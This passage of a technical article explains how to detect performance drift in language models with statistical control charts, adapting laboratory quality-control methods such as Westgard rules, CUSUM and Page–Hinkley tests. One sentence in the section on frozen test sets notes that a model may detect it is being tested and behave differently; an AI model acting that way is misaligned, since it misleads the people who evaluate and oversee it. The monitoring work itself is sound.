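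Variation between days can be much larger than sampling error. AI Stupid Level analysed 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models and found a standard deviation of 2.80 points within a day and 8.43 points between daily medians. A team that used the 2.80 figure to set 95% limits would place them 5.5 points either side of the average. If all the variation between days were healthy and the daily medians roughly followed a bell curve, those limits would flag about half of all days.

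But the 8.43 points may include real changes in the models. AI Stupid Level also lists changes in the mix of tasks, missing readings and revisions to its own methods as possible contributors, and it deliberately varies its prompts between batches. Suppose healthy models varied by only 2.80 points between days. Limits based on the 8.43 points would then be 16.5 points from the average and would catch a 10-point fall on only about 1% of days.

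Other work has found less variation over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles and suggest server load as a possible cause.

Their figures are also compatible with no cycles. Individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling error alone should give averages of ten scores a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. Their results imply a total variance of 0.0069, which is almost the same. They also tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Six frequencies passed, when about four would be expected to pass by chance.

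*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller check, in which GPT-4.1 repeated one task over five days, including a weekend. The average results were fairly stable, but responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. Response-time limits based only on weekend readings could therefore cause false alarms every Monday, so the baseline should cover whole weeks.

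Variation between days seems to depend heavily on the test and the provider, so a team should measure its own. The simplest method is to calculate the spread from the daily readings, which include both sampling variation and variation between days, rather than from the error margin of a single run. To find out how much of that spread is normal for an unchanged model, the team can run a second model whose files and servers it controls. That model cannot change without the team's knowledge, so its variation must come from sampling or the test conditions. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend a similar comparison between hosted models and locally run ones.

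### How long the baseline should be

A team that collects daily readings for two weeks and sets limits at two standard deviations either side of the mean will flag about 7.5% of healthy readings. The rate would be about 5% if the team knew the true mean and standard deviation, but 14 readings give only rough estimates of them. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the false alarm rate for a baseline of n readings is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution and n − 1 degrees of freedom is more than 2/√(1 + 1/n) from zero.

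| Days in baseline | Healthy readings flagged | False flags per day on 40 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.1% | 4.4 |
| 14 | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 2.4 |
| 90 | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.6% | 1.8 |

These rates are averages over many possible baselines, and the rate for a single metric can be higher. A standard deviation estimated from 14 readings is often wrong by 20%. If the estimate is 20% too low, the limits are only 1.6 true standard deviations from the mean, and they will flag 11% of healthy readings for as long as the team keeps that baseline.

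With 14 baseline readings, setting the limits at 2.24 standard deviations from the mean instead of 2 brings the average false alarm rate back to 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. This correction assumes that healthy readings follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the team could use the lowest and highest baseline readings as its limits. A new healthy reading then falls outside them with probability 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of baseline readings. That is 13% for 14 readings, and it takes 39 readings to reach 5%. Medical laboratories prefer to set normal ranges from at least 120 people, equivalent to four months of daily readings. Many teams will change the model or its prompts before then.

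As a compromise, a team can use the RCV's shortcut and borrow the spread from the previous version, which has a longer record on the same test, while estimating the new model's average from its own first readings. If the borrowed spread is right, a multiplier of only 2.03 gives a 5% false-alarm rate with 14 readings. If the new model varies more than the old one, false alarms will be more frequent, so the team should switch to the new model's own spread once it has enough readings.

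### Faults hidden in the baseline

A long, steady baseline can still contain a fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. A model's score could stay the same for months, and comparing it with past scores would not reveal the problem. Broken tasks can also make a change in the model look smaller. If the model fails every broken task regardless of its ability, a 10-point drop on the working tasks lowers the overall score by only 7 points.

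Temporary faults during the baseline period widen the limits. Suppose a server problem lowers the pass rate from 80% to 72% on three of the 14 baseline days. The mean drops to about 78.3% and the standard deviation roughly doubles to 3.9 points, which puts the lower limit near 70.4%. If the same problem comes back, the dashboard will flag it on only about 21% of the days it occurs, compared with 98% if the limits had been set from healthy readings alone.

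The team should exclude days with a known incident, but not readings that are merely extreme, since a healthy model produces some of those too. If the team deletes every reading outside the central 95% and recalculates the standard deviation, the new limits will flag about 9% of healthy readings.

Foy and colleagues faced the same problem with patients who had passing illnesses. They used only outpatient blood counts taken more than 30 days from any other blood test. They then used a statistical model to sort each person's results into up to three clusters, and took the centre of the largest as the set-point. A team with a long record could do something similar, or use the median, which a few bad days hardly affect.

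Slow declines are harder to exclude. Many teams use a rolling baseline, which always covers the most recent days. If the pass rate falls by 0.1 points a day and the baseline covers the previous 30 days, the baseline average stays 1.55 points above the current level, which is less than one standard deviation. The dashboard would rarely flag this model, even though it was losing three points a month. A fixed baseline or a fixed requirement would eventually show the decline.

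### When to restart the baseline

A baseline is useful only while the test and its settings stay the same. When Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired faulty tasks for version 2.1 of its test, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1% with no change to the model. A test can also change without the team editing it. In nine of the tasks, outside software or services had changed since the benchmark was created. Revisions can also affect the spread of scores. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has less noise in its scores than version 3.0 because it produces fewer timeouts and errors, so limits from the older version could be too wide even if the average had not moved.

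A model's normal score depends on its settings as much as on its tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, another coding model, solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0 in one framework. A new grader can also shift scores, just as a different laboratory machine can shift blood measurements. Tozzo and colleagues had to exclude average platelet size from their study because its values varied between machines.

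AI Stupid Level gives each configuration of its benchmark an identifier based on its content. If a task, prompt rule, test or scoring rule changes, the identifier changes and the tracker starts a new baseline for the affected metrics. Edits that cannot affect scores, such as changes to code comments, do not restart the baseline. The tracker also records any version identifier that a provider returns with its answers. A new version identifier is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the model itself has changed.

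If the team restarts the baseline as soon as it installs a model update, any fault in the new version becomes part of the baseline. Running the old and new versions side by side first is safer. If each version has seven daily readings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the team can detect a change of roughly 2 points at the 95% level.

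Testing both versions on the same questions also makes it possible to detect smaller differences. Wang calculates that if the analysis ignores this pairing, two models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval's 164 questions for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging scores over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

The same overlap works when the test changes. The team can run the old and new versions on an unchanged model for a week or two and measure how far the scores shift. The new version's scores also start the new baseline, but with only 7 to 14 of them, the team should set wider limits or use the old version's spread until it has more.

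## How laboratories set alarm limits for their own instruments

A dashboard measures the same system every day, so the closer medical comparison is a laboratory checking its analyser, the machine that runs the blood tests. Most laboratories check their analysers at least once a day, and many set the alarm limits at two standard deviations (2 SD) from the mean, a range that covers about the central 95% of results. These limits caused so many false alarms that laboratory scientists developed other rules.

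### Control materials and control charts

Staff check an analyser with a control material, a stable sample whose value they know. As the clinical chemist James Westgard (2003) explains in *Internal quality control*, they first measure it repeatedly while the analyser is working normally, and calculate the mean and standard deviation (SD). They then measure it again with each run, or batch of patients' samples, and plot the result on a Levey–Jennings chart, which has lines at the mean and at fixed numbers of SDs on either side. For a cholesterol control with a mean of 200 milligrams per decilitre and an SD of 4, the 2 SD limits are 192 and 208. If a control result breaks the laboratory's rules, staff reject the run and hold back the patients' results until they have fixed the problem.

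Medical laboratories took their method of setting alarm limits from factories. Westgard (2011), in *QC Past, Present and Future*, traces it to Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Laboratories in the 1930s, who recommended limits of 3 standard deviations (SD) and treated 2 SD only as a warning. The pathologists Levey and Jennings brought the charts into medical laboratories in 1950, and two years later Henry and Segalove adapted them to single measurements of a stable control. Despite Shewhart's recommendation, laboratories commonly used 2 SD limits to reject runs.

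### Why 2 SD limits failed

With one control per run, 2 SD limits reject about 5% of sound runs, those in which the analyser is working properly. But US regulations require at least two controls, and a run fails if any control is outside its limits. Westgard's *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* reports that 9% of sound runs are rejected with two controls, about 14% with three and almost 18% with four. By the 1970s, some analysers ran 20 tests on each sample. Two controls per test would give 40 readings, the same number as on the example dashboard, so most sound runs would contain at least one false alarm.

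Many laboratories responded by repeating the control until the result fell within its limits. Westgard QC's *Repeated, Repeated, Got Lucky!* (2001), titled after an entry in one laboratory's records, describes a common procedure. If the control is outside its limits, staff measure it again. If it is still outside, they prepare a fresh control and measure that up to twice. They look for a fault only after all four measurements fail.

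This almost eliminates false alarms, since a sound analyser would fail four independent measurements only about four times in a million. But it hides real faults. If a fault shifts every reading by 2 SD, each measurement has a 50% chance of being outside the limits, and all four are outside only 6% of the time. A laboratory that used 3 SD limits and never repeated a control would catch the same fault in 16% of runs.

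The habit persists in many of the laboratories surveyed for *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Sten Westgard, 2025), which drew on over 1,280 responses from around the world. Of these laboratories, 52% used 2 SD limits on every test, 75% repeated the control after an alarm, and just over 5% repeated it as often as necessary. A third had an alarm every day. Laboratories chose whether to respond, so these figures may not be typical.

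Westgard and Westgard (2011), in *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today*, warn that staff who see many false alarms learn to treat every alarm as false. They accept that allowing a single repeat, with a fixed rule for interpreting it, would be better than rejecting every run outside 2 SD, but they doubt laboratories would stop at one repeat.

### The Westgard rules

In 1981, James Westgard and three colleagues published what laboratories now call the Westgard rules, which use patterns of readings as well as single readings. In most of the rules' names, the first number is how many readings the rule counts, and the second is how many standard deviations from the mean those readings must be to trigger it.

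| Rule | What breaks it | Error it mainly detects | Chance with a healthy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One reading more than 2 SD from the mean | Either kind (a warning) | 4.6% |
| 1-3s | One reading more than 3 SD from the mean | Random | 0.27% |
| 2-2s | Two readings in a row more than 2 SD from the mean, on the same side | Systematic | 0.10% |
| R-4s | Two readings in the same run, one more than 2 SD above the mean and the other more than 2 SD below it | Random | 0.10% |
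| 4-1s | Four readings in a row more than 1 SD from the mean, on the same side | Systematic | 0.13% |
| 10-x | Ten readings in a row on the same side of the mean | Systematic | 0.20% |

Systematic error shifts all the readings in one direction, while random error scatters them more widely. The chances in the last column assume independent readings that follow a bell curve. Each rejection rule has a low false-alarm rate because its pattern is rare in a healthy system. For example, a reading has a 2.3% chance of being more than 2 SD above the mean, so two in a row have a chance of about 0.05%. Two in a row more than 2 SD below the mean are equally likely, which brings the total for 2-2s to 0.10%.

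In the 1981 version, the 1-2s rule was only a warning. When a reading fell beyond 2 SD, staff checked the other rules and rejected the run only if it broke one of them. This saved work when people plotted the charts by hand, and it let laboratories stop rejecting runs at 2 SD. Sten Westgard (2025), in *What we get rong about Westgard Rules*, now advises against using 2 SD even as a warning, because modern laboratories run so many tests that false warnings are too frequent. Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* gives the same advice, and estimates that switching from 1-2s to the full set of rules lowers false rejections from 9% to 3% of runs with two controls.

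The pass rate in the running example shows how the rules work together. Its mean is 80% and its standard deviation is 2 points, so the lower limits are 78%, 76% and 74%. Suppose the team records these 12 daily readings and takes no action.

| Day | Pass rate | Distance from mean | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6% | −2.2 SD | 1-2s |
| 2 | 80.6% | +0.3 SD | |
| 3 | 79.2% | −0.4 SD | |
| 4 | 77.6% | −1.2 SD | |
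| 5 | 77.0% | −1.5 SD | |
| 6 | 77.8% | −1.1 SD | |
| 7 | 76.6% | −1.7 SD | 4-1s |
| 8 | 75.4% | −2.3 SD | 1-2s, 4-1s |
| 9 | 75.0% | −2.5 SD | 1-2s, 2-2s, 4-1s |
| 10 | 79.0% | −0.5 SD | |
| 11 | 78.4% | −0.8 SD | |
| 12 | 73.6% | −3.2 SD | 1-2s, 1-3s, 10-x |

With 2 SD limits, the team would investigate on day 1, when the low reading could easily be chance. With 3 SD limits alone, it would wait until day 12. The 4-1s rule raises a flag on day 7, although none of the four readings is beyond 2 SD. If the team checked the other rules only after a 2 SD warning, it would not notice this pattern until day 8. Westgard's *QC – The Multirule Interpretation* describes a similar case among 20 cholesterol runs, where a 4-1s pattern in run 12 goes unreported because no reading has crossed 2 SD. A computer can check every rule on every reading, so a dashboard doesn't need to wait for a 2 SD warning before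 applying the other rules.

The R-4s rule compares two readings from the same run, so it does not apply to this series, where the team takes only one reading a day. If the team had found and fixed a fault on day 7, it would have had to restart the counts, because the earlier readings would no longer have described the system.

### How well the rules work

*Multisite Validation that "Westgard Rules" are cost-efficient and effective* (Plaut, 2005) supports the change from 2 SD limits. The seven laboratories in the study used to repeat a control whenever it was outside 2 SD, often more than once. They switched to three rules, 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s, and looked for a fault only when a control broke one of them. Plaut concludes that repeats fell by more than 90%. Results reached doctors sooner, and staff were less frustrated.

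The size of the fall is uncertain. Elsewhere in the report, Plaut gives it as at least 85%, based partly on calculated probabilities rather than counts alone. The calculation also contains an error, since the false-alarm rates Plaut lists for the three rules total 1.1% for two controls, not the stated 1.5%. Plaut had no comparison group and could not quantify the savings.

More importantly, the study did not measure how many real faults the new rules missed. The laboratories passed the external quality checks that Plaut lists, but a laboratory with stable instruments would probably have passed under either set of rules. The drop in repeats is also unsurprising, since the laboratories had widened their limits.

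In *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020) measured both sides of the trade-off by simulating a million readings for each of several sizes of shift. They used one control at a time, which matches a dashboard metric with one reading a day. The table below applies their rates to the example dashboard, where a 4-point fall in the pass rate is a shift of 2 SD. The first row is a direct calculation for comparison.

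| Rules | False-alarm rate per reading | Healthy days with a false flag (40 independent metrics) | Sensitivity to a 2 SD shift, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | 4.6% | 84% | 50% |
| 1-3s | 0.27% | 10% | 16% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s | 0.36% | 13% | 24% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s, 4-1s | 0.46% | 17% | 29% |
| All except 1-2s | 0.63% | 22% | 29% |

Adding the 2-2s and 4-1s rules nearly doubles the sensitivity of 3 SD limits. Also adding 10-x and R-4s produces more false alarms but almost no extra sensitivity, so Walker and colleagues recommend a smaller set of rules. R-4s doesn't help detect a shift because it flags readings on opposite sides of the mean, though it may help when scatter increases.

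The case against 10-x is weaker for small shifts. For a shift of 1 SD, adding 10-x to the first three rules raises the chance of detecting it from 6.0% to 7.7% per reading, about as much as adding 2-2s to 1-3s does. Walker and colleagues argue that shifts this small often don't matter in a laboratory. But 1 SD of the pass rate is 2 points, and some teams would want to know about a lasting 2-point fall.

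The simulation also casts doubt on using the broken rule to diagnose a fault. Westgard associates 1-3s with random error, but when Walker and colleagues simulated a systematic shift of 3 SD and checked 1-3s first, that rule accounted for 84% of the alarms. A team that read every 1-3s flag as extra scatter would therefore misdiagnose most shifts of that size.

Counting rules also discard information about how far each reading is from the mean. Two control readings that are both 1.9 SD too high break neither 1-3s nor 2-2s. But the average of two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.71 SD, so an average 1.9 SD too high is 2.7 of those smaller standard deviations from the mean. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) compared rules based on this average with similar Westgard rules for two measurements of the same control. The combination of 1-3s and 2-2s detected a shift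 of 2.35 SD 59% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.63%. By the study's formula, a rule based on the average would detect the shift 72% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

The study covered one hypothetical instrument and only systematic error, but the mean's advantage in detecting a shift is a general statistical result. A dashboard team could use it by running a test twice a day and averaging the results. The benefit would be smaller if much of the variation were between days, because two readings on the same day share that variation. Cumulative charts apply a similar idea across days by adding up small deviations over many readings.

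### Matching the rule to the metric

Laboratories no longer need the same rules for every test. Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues (2025), in *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, describe a hospital in Barcelona that chose rules for 35 tests using a measure called sigma:

sigma = (largest acceptable error − known bias) / standard deviation

A high sigma means that normal scatter is small compared with an error that would matter. At start-up, the hospital used limits of 2.5 SD and one control for tests with a sigma of 6 or more. Tests with a sigma between 4 and 5 needed several rules and four control measurements. Below 4, no start-up rule reached the hospital's target of 90% sensitivity, and the measurement itself had to improve. Once the analyser had passed the start-up check, the hospital generally used looser rules to reduce false alarms. A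 dashboard team could likewise use stricter rules, or more readings, just after an update.

Many dashboard metrics would fall well short of this standard. With 3 SD limits, the team would need a standard deviation of about 0.93 points to have a 90% chance of catching a 4-point fall in the pass rate from a single reading. That would take roughly 1,800 fresh questions a day instead of 400. Many laboratory instruments are far more precise relative to the errors that matter, so single readings with wide limits work better there than on this dashboard.

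A short baseline also makes the rules less reliable. With 14 baseline readings, the estimated mean is typically wrong by about 0.27 SD. An error of that size raises the chance that ten readings in a row from a healthy metric fall on one side of the mean, triggering the 10-x rule, from 0.20% to 0.67%. A weekly cycle or a slow change in server load could raise it further, because neighbouring readings would no longer be independent. The 10-x rule therefore suits metrics with a long, steady record.

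### Frozen controls for a dashboard

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* already proposes control charts for AI models used in hospitals. But while an analyser's control material can come with a value that its manufacturer has established, nobody can certify the correct refusal rate for a model.

This matters less for detecting change, because a control only has to stay the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about judge models, whose errors cancel out in a comparison if they are the same before and after a change. Sten Westgard advises laboratories to calculate limits from their own measurements even when the manufacturer supplies a range, because a supplied range can be so wide that a nominal 3 SD limit is actually at 6 SD.

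A frozen test set, which uses the same questions, prompts, settings and grader every day, is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's control material. But unlike a blood sample, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case its score will not reflect its behaviour with users.

With a frozen test set alone, a team cannot tell whether a changed score comes from the model or from the test conditions. To help separate the two, it can run the same test on a frozen model, one that it hosts itself and never changes. If both models' scores fall, the test conditions are the likelier cause.

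The same method works when people do the grading. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Of 18 frequently judged models that were frozen, meaning their versions had not changed, 17 received a rising share of "both are bad" votes. The average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. When Chen and colleagues estimated the trend from other frozen models and subtracted it, only 0.19 points a month remained. Without frozen models for comparison, nearly all of these models would have seemed to be getting worse.

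A team can check a judge model by having it rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The answers and human scores don't change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge became stricter after item 300. On the harder of two datasets, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed the change to the product in the other ten. In half of the runs the product had also got worse, but the method is designed to report only the judge when both change.

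Li's results also show that a team has to measure its controls often enough. The 110 correct results required 200 stored answers and one re-scoring for every five items. In another experiment, with 50 stored answers and a quarter as many re-scorings, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Evidence of a problem built up faster in the main scores than in the controls.

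If the team also checks a frozen model's scores on the 30 metrics that come from tests, it will get about 1.4 more false flags a day with 2 SD limits, or about 0.08 more with 3 SD limits. The team could instead plot the difference between the live and frozen models' scores, which removes any variation they share but adds the frozen model's sampling error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, subtracting the frozen score reduces the total scatter only when the shared variation between days has a standard deviation larger than 2 points.

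A team that uses only one frozen model may also miss some problems. Laboratories often use a high and a low control because an analyser can go wrong at one end of its range, as happens in run 10 of Westgard's cholesterol example. If a weak frozen model fails every hard question, its scores cannot reveal that the grader has started marking correct answers to those questions as wrong. A team could add a stronger frozen model to cover them. Frozen answers also need occasional renewal, because if people's standards change, the old human scores no longer represent what the team wants the judge to measure. Li recommends refreshing the set and taking a new baseline.

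## Allowing for repeated readings over time

Almost any fixed limit will eventually flag a healthy metric, even if it flags only one healthy reading in 370, because a dashboard takes readings every day for as long as the model is in use. A team therefore has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm and how long it can wait to detect a real fault.

### Average run length

The average run length of a chart is the mean number of readings before it raises a flag. If readings are independent and each has a probability α of crossing the limits, then

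average run length = 1/α

With one reading a day, a healthy metric with limits at the central 95% raises its first flag after 20 days on average. This average wait is called the average run length. With 3 SD limits, which give a healthy metric a 0.27% chance of a flag each day, it is 370 days. A dashboard of 40 independent healthy metrics with 3 SD limits has a 10.3% chance of at least one flag each day, so its average run length is about ten days. With 95% limits, the dashboard's average run length is little more than one day.

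The time to the first false flag varies widely around these averages. A single healthy metric with 3 SD limits has an 8% chance of a false flag in its first 30 days and a 50% chance within about 256 days. The 40-metric dashboard has a one in ten chance of a false flag on the first day and about a one in 25 chance of going more than a month without one. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the limits are too tight.

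Average run length also measures how quickly a chart finds a fault, so it should be long when the model is healthy and short when it is not. If the pass rate in the example falls by 4 points (2 SD), it will be outside the 3 SD limits on 16% of days, and the chart will take 6.3 days on average to flag the fall. A 2-point fall will take 44 days on average to flag.

### When one day resembles the next

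The formula assumes that daily readings are independent. In practice, successive readings will be correlated if, for example, a server stays busy for several days or a batch of unusually hard prompts lasts a week.

If the team has calculated its limits from the full spread of daily readings over a long period, correlation between days clusters the flags without changing their average number, as correlation between metrics does. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive days and limits at the central 95%, a flag has about a 19% chance of being followed by another the next day, compared with 5% for independent readings. Because the flags cluster, the average wait for the first one rises from 20 days to about 24, or from 370 days to about 395 with 3 SD limits.

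Correlation causes many more false alarms when the team estimates the spread in a way that ignores it. Some control charts, for example, estimate the spread from the differences between successive readings. A correlation of 0.5 makes those differences smaller, so the estimated standard deviation is only 71% of the true one. Limits meant to be at 3 SD are then at 2.1 SD, and they flag 3.4% of healthy readings, or one in 29 instead of one in 370.

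A team can check whether readings are related to earlier ones by calculating the correlation between each reading and the next, but a short record gives a poor estimate. From 30 independent readings, the calculated correlation will often be as large as 0.3, positive or negative. Weekly cycles need a separate check, since they may show up only when the team compares readings seven days apart.

### Fresh data and growing pools

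A daily chart tests fresh data each day. Some teams instead add each day's results to one pool and retest the whole pool, perhaps stopping when the difference from the baseline becomes significant. Suppose the model is healthy, each test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and the pool grows by the same amount before each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is as follows.

| Looks so far | Fresh data at each look | One growing pool |
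|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly for a growing pool of data, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before, but it never stops rising. By the time the pool has grown tenfold, nine-tenths of the data is new, and the test has had nearly a second independent chance to raise a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap, because any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if a team keeps applying it to an endless stream of data.

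A growing pool is also slow to reveal a new fault. If the pass rate falls by 4 points after 100 healthy days, the pool's average drops by only 0.36 points over the next ten days. That is 1.9 standard errors, still short of the 5% threshold. A 3 SD chart of daily readings would flag the same fall after six days on average.

### Three windows on one tracker

MarginLab, whose tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day, reported in January 2026 that the agent had become significantly worse. The monthly pass rate was 54% across 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. The pass rate had been as low as 50% on a single day, but the tracker treated that 8-point fall as noise.

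The standard errors explain why the smaller fall counted for more. If the true pass rate is 58%, they are

one day: √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 7.0 points

one month: √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 1.9 points

The one-day fall is 1.1 standard errors, and a healthy agent would score at least that badly on about one day in six. The monthly fall is 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

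That 4% applies only if MarginLab knew the baseline exactly. If the 58% had come from another 655 runs, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and chance would produce a difference of at least 4 points about 14% of the time. Variation between days would weaken the evidence further, but reusing the same 50 tasks each day would strengthen it.

MarginLab also tested daily, weekly and monthly windows, each at the 95% level, and reported any significant change. The windows overlap because today's runs count in all three. Allowing for this, a healthy agent would show a significant change in at least one window on about 13% of days, compared with 14% if the windows were independent. Over 30 days, the daily window alone has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm in the monthly window is rarer but tends to persist, because 29 of the 30 days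 in tomorrow's window are already in today's.

A real fault did overlap with the alert. An engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team wrote that the company introduced a problem in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. But at 50 tasks a day, those three days account for only 150 of the 655 runs. Those runs alone would have lowered the monthly rate by 4 points only if their pass rate was about 17 points below the baseline. Either the fault was severe, or chance or something else contributed.

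In a Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces, a co-author of the SWE-bench test recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times each day and averaging the results. By the formula above, that would reduce the daily standard error to between 0.9 and 1.3 points but require 30 to 60 times as many runs. MarginLab's developer put the cost of running the existing 50 tasks at $100 to $150 a day at normal prices. Pooling several days is cheaper but delays detection. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later cut-offs as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400.

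Another way to limit repeated looks is to fix their dates in advance. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, a tracker that gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day. NinjaHawk chose questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, because it was always right or always wrong on about 97% of the 2,336 candidates. Before the data came in, NinjaHawk wrote a plan to compare each later ten-day window with the first. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first window, 59.2% in the second and 57.1% in the third. The standard error of each change from the first window was 1.8 points, so neither change was significant.

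Thirty days of readings therefore produced only two tests. With the project's 99% confidence threshold, the chance of any false alarm was at most about 2%. The drawback is low sensitivity. NinjaHawk estimates that a window can reliably reveal only a change of about 6.6 points or more, and a sudden fault may go undetected until the window ends. NinjaHawk has since extended the series to 45 days, which adds another test and raises the maximum false-alarm chance to about 3%.

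### Adding up small deviations

A 3 SD chart forgets each reading as soon as the next one arrives, so ten slightly low readings in a row count for nothing. The Westgard rules partly correct this by looking for runs. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, goes further and adds up the deviations themselves. For a metric where a fall is bad, the sum after day t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the day's reading, μ is the baseline mean and k is a tolerance. The sum starts at zero. Each day the team adds how many points the reading fell below the mean, then subtracts the tolerance. The team resets a negative sum to zero so that a long healthy period cannot hide a later fault. The chart flags the model when the sum exceeds a threshold, h.

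The usual tolerance, k, is half the fault that the team most wants to catch, so for a 2-point fall in the pass rate, k is 1 point. The team then chooses the threshold, h, to give the run length it wants. If the team also uses a second sum to detect rises, a threshold of about 9.5 points, or 4.77 SD, gives an average run length of 370 days, the same as that of a 3 SD chart. The next table shows the chart for the first eight days of the pass-rate series used earlier for the Westgard rules.

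| Day | Pass rate | Points below 80% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 80.6% | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 77.0% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 77.8% | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 76.6% | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 75.4% | 4.6 | 12.2 |

The sum crosses the threshold on day 8, four days before any reading falls below the 3 SD limit. The 4-1s rule was a day faster, but it raises more false alarms. A CUSUM also gives a best estimate of when the fault began, which is the day after the sum was last at zero (here, day 1).

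The average delay depends on the size of the fault. Both charts below have an average run length of 370 days on a healthy metric, and the fault begins when the cumulative sum is at zero.

| Fall in pass rate | 3 SD chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 155 days | 35 days |
| 2 points | 44 days | 10 days |
| 4 points | 6.3 days | 3.9 days |
| 6 points | 2.0 days | 2.5 days |
| 8 points | 1.2 days | 1.9 days |

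A CUSUM detects small, lasting faults much faster and large ones slightly slower. Some teams run both charts, which causes more false alarms unless they widen the limits on each.

The gap in detection time between the two charts grows when false alarms have to be rare. If the team wants only one false alarm a year from all 40 metrics, each metric needs an average run length of about 14,600 days. An ordinary chart would then need limits at almost 4 SD and would take nearly 700 days to flag a 2-point fall. A CUSUM with the same tolerance would need a threshold of about 17 points and would flag the same fall in 17 days.

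These figures depend heavily on the baseline, because the same small error enters the sum every day. If a 14-day baseline puts the mean about half a point too high, which is a typical error, healthy readings look low, and a sum that tracks falls raises a false alarm about every 110 days instead of every 740. Correlation between days is also more harmful here than on an ordinary chart. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a long sum roughly triples, and false alarms occur about once a month instead of every 740 days. A team should therefore run past healthy readings through a CUSUM before relying on a threshold from a textbook table.

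### The Page–Hinkley test on a public tracker

The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative of the CUSUM that needs no separate baseline. It compares each reading with the mean of all readings so far:

U_t = U_(t−1) + (x̄_t − x_t) − δ

x̄_t is the running mean up to day t and δ is the tolerance. The test raises a flag when U_t exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a threshold, λ. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as setting a CUSUM back to zero, so with a fixed mean the two methods would be identical.

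AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* says the tracker runs this test on the daily median scores of 25 models, separately for coding, reasoning and tool use. The tolerance is 0.01, and the threshold is 0.30 for coding and reasoning and 0.50 on three consecutive daily runs for tool use. These values make sense only if scores run from 0 to 1, so the tolerance is one point out of 100 and the 0.30 threshold is 30 points. Each detector starts working after ten days of scores.

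A running mean is convenient, but after a model gets worse, the mean gradually falls toward the new scores. If a model's score is steady for 30 days and then drops, with no daily noise, the coding detector flags a 10-point fall on the fourth day of lower scores, a 5-point fall on the tenth and a 3-point fall on the 27th. It never flags a 2-point fall, because the running mean drops to within one point of the new level before the sum reaches 30.

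The statistic is a distance from the lowest point, so it can't be negative, and an unlucky run of low scores will eventually push it over the threshold. AI Stupid Level's explanation that random noise cancels out and leaves the statistic near zero is right on average. How soon a false alarm occurs depends strongly on the scatter. If a healthy model's daily medians are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the coding detector raises a false alarm about once in 20 years. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it raises one about every six months, and with 8 points, about every five weeks. One threshold for 25 models therefore doesn't give them all the same false-alarm rate.

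The tracker's actual record covers 73 days. AI Stupid Level counted seven uncorroborated alerts in 1,332 model-days (a model-day is one model watched for one day), or about one per 190 model-days. At that rate, 25 models would produce one every 7.6 days. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 90 to one in 470 model-days, if alerts occur independently.

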